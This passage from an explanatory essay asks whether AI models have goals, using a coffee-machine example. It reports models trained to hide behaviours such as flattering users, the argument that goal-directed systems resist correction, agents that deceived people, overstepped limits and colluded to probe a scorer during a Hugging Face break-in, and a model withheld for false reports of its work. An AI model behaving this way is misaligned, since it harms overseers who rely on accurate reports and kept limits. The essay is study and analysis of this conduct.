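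A model with consistent answers may still not act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that preferences inferred from those choices described the models' actions much better than their stated preferences did. For an engineer, a model's answers to a questionnaire, like Ana's evening resolutions, may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

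A machine that only estimates someone else's preferences can also be inconsistent. Suppose a language model judges that Ana would pay £3 for a coffee and £2 for a tea. It should then also judge that she would be indifferent between keeping the coffee and swapping it for the tea plus £1. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, compared judgements of this kind and found that no single utility function could reproduce them. If the engineer instructs the machine to maximise Ana's utility, it may have no definite estimate of her utility to maximise.

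### Searching for a hidden aim

In most of these experiments, nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to tell how well the test worked. Researchers can get round this by training a model to behave in a certain way and to conceal it, then seeing whether an investigator finds out. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users to flatter them, opposing AI regulation, or favouring a particular country, and asking the model directly does not reveal it.

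An AI investigator then questioned the models using different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts, which supports Friedman and Duede's emphasis on behaviour in many settings. The audits' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It was easier to expose in models that had learned it from invented documents than in those that had learned it from demonstrations, and training models better not to confess made it harder still to expose.

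An engineer who audits Ana's machine and finds no loyalty to the coffee manufacturer should therefore be only somewhat reassured. The same audit might miss a loyalty that came about in another way. A goal that develops by accident during training is also harder to define than a planted behaviour, and it might not match any description the investigator thinks to try.

### What "trying" has to mean

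Paul Christiano, who led the early work on training neural networks from human comparisons, calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Under this definition, Ana's machine can still be aligned if it serves her ordinary coffee because somebody mislabeled the decaf. It isn't aligned if it serves her decaf only to get its approval button pressed, even though Ana would notice no difference that morning.

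To apply the definition, an engineer needs a way to test whether a system is trying to achieve a goal, whether or not it succeeds. Everitt and colleagues' score is such a test for goals that someone can state in a prompt and grade. What Ana wants is harder to grade, and the prompt "Help Ana" leaves most of it out.

The argument that capable AI systems will resist correction also depends on their having goals. A system that aims at a lasting result will achieve less of it if people switch it off or change its aim, so it has a reason to stop them, whatever the result is. Xu and Rivera accordingly treat goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an advanced system to pursue unintended goals. If a model has no aim beyond its current prompt, the argument loses most of its force, because a person can change the aim by typing a new prompt.

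Some researchers expect such aims to appear as models take on longer projects. Completing a long project means returning to the same target after every setback, and they count that as wanting the target. Critics reply that a model can keep working out the next step of a project without caring whether anyone finishes it. That may be true of the model alone, but if a program repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries that step out, the two together will work around obstacles as though they wanted the project finished. Engineers can test separately whether they would also work around a person trying to stop them.

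The evidence so far suggests that agents can go too far to complete a task without seeking power for its own sake. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues' finding about reversed preferences is more worrying, but it comes from questionnaire answers, which predict actions poorly.

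### Two judgements about motive

Investigators have to ascribe motives to AI systems without an agreed definition. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary of the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

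The investigators inferred these motives largely from the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. This reasoning is imperfect evidence because, as Friedman and Duede note, models' accounts of what they are doing are often misleading. METR also had too much of it to analyze without leaving a lot of the work to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

However, the agents' actions support the conclusion. They had already found a way to produce the answers, and an agent that wanted only the answers could have stopped there. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

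It is harder to explain why some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the rest. An agent that wanted only to pass its own test wouldn't do this. These agents may have wanted the whole group to pass, or they may simply have done what other agents asked. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving agents requests that don't help the group and seeing whether they still comply.

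Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%, and takes this as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve them. This is weak evidence of motivation, because agents have no reason to ask for help with tasks they find easy. According to METR, the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

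The other case is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One concerned staying within its authorised scope and the other reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

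The word "deceptive" implies a motive, but a false report doesn't establish one. A model may falsely report that it ran a check to get credit for it, or because it has lost track of what it did. OpenAI didn't need to know which was true to hold the model back, because users would have received false reports either way.

Friedman and Duede think that safety work can often leave open whether a model has beliefs or desires. Whether people can steer a model, trust it or use it depends on what it does across many kinds of conversation, with different tools and instructions, and researchers can study that behavior without answering the question. This approach suits decisions about release, and the people who make them can avoid a dispute that nobody is close to settling.

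The evaluation is less helpful to the engineers who have to repair the model. If the model misreports its work because it loses track of what it has done, a better record of its actions might be enough to fix the problem. If it misreports to satisfy its graders, penalising the false reports they catch could teach it to make only the kind they miss. Its scores on the evaluation would improve in both cases.
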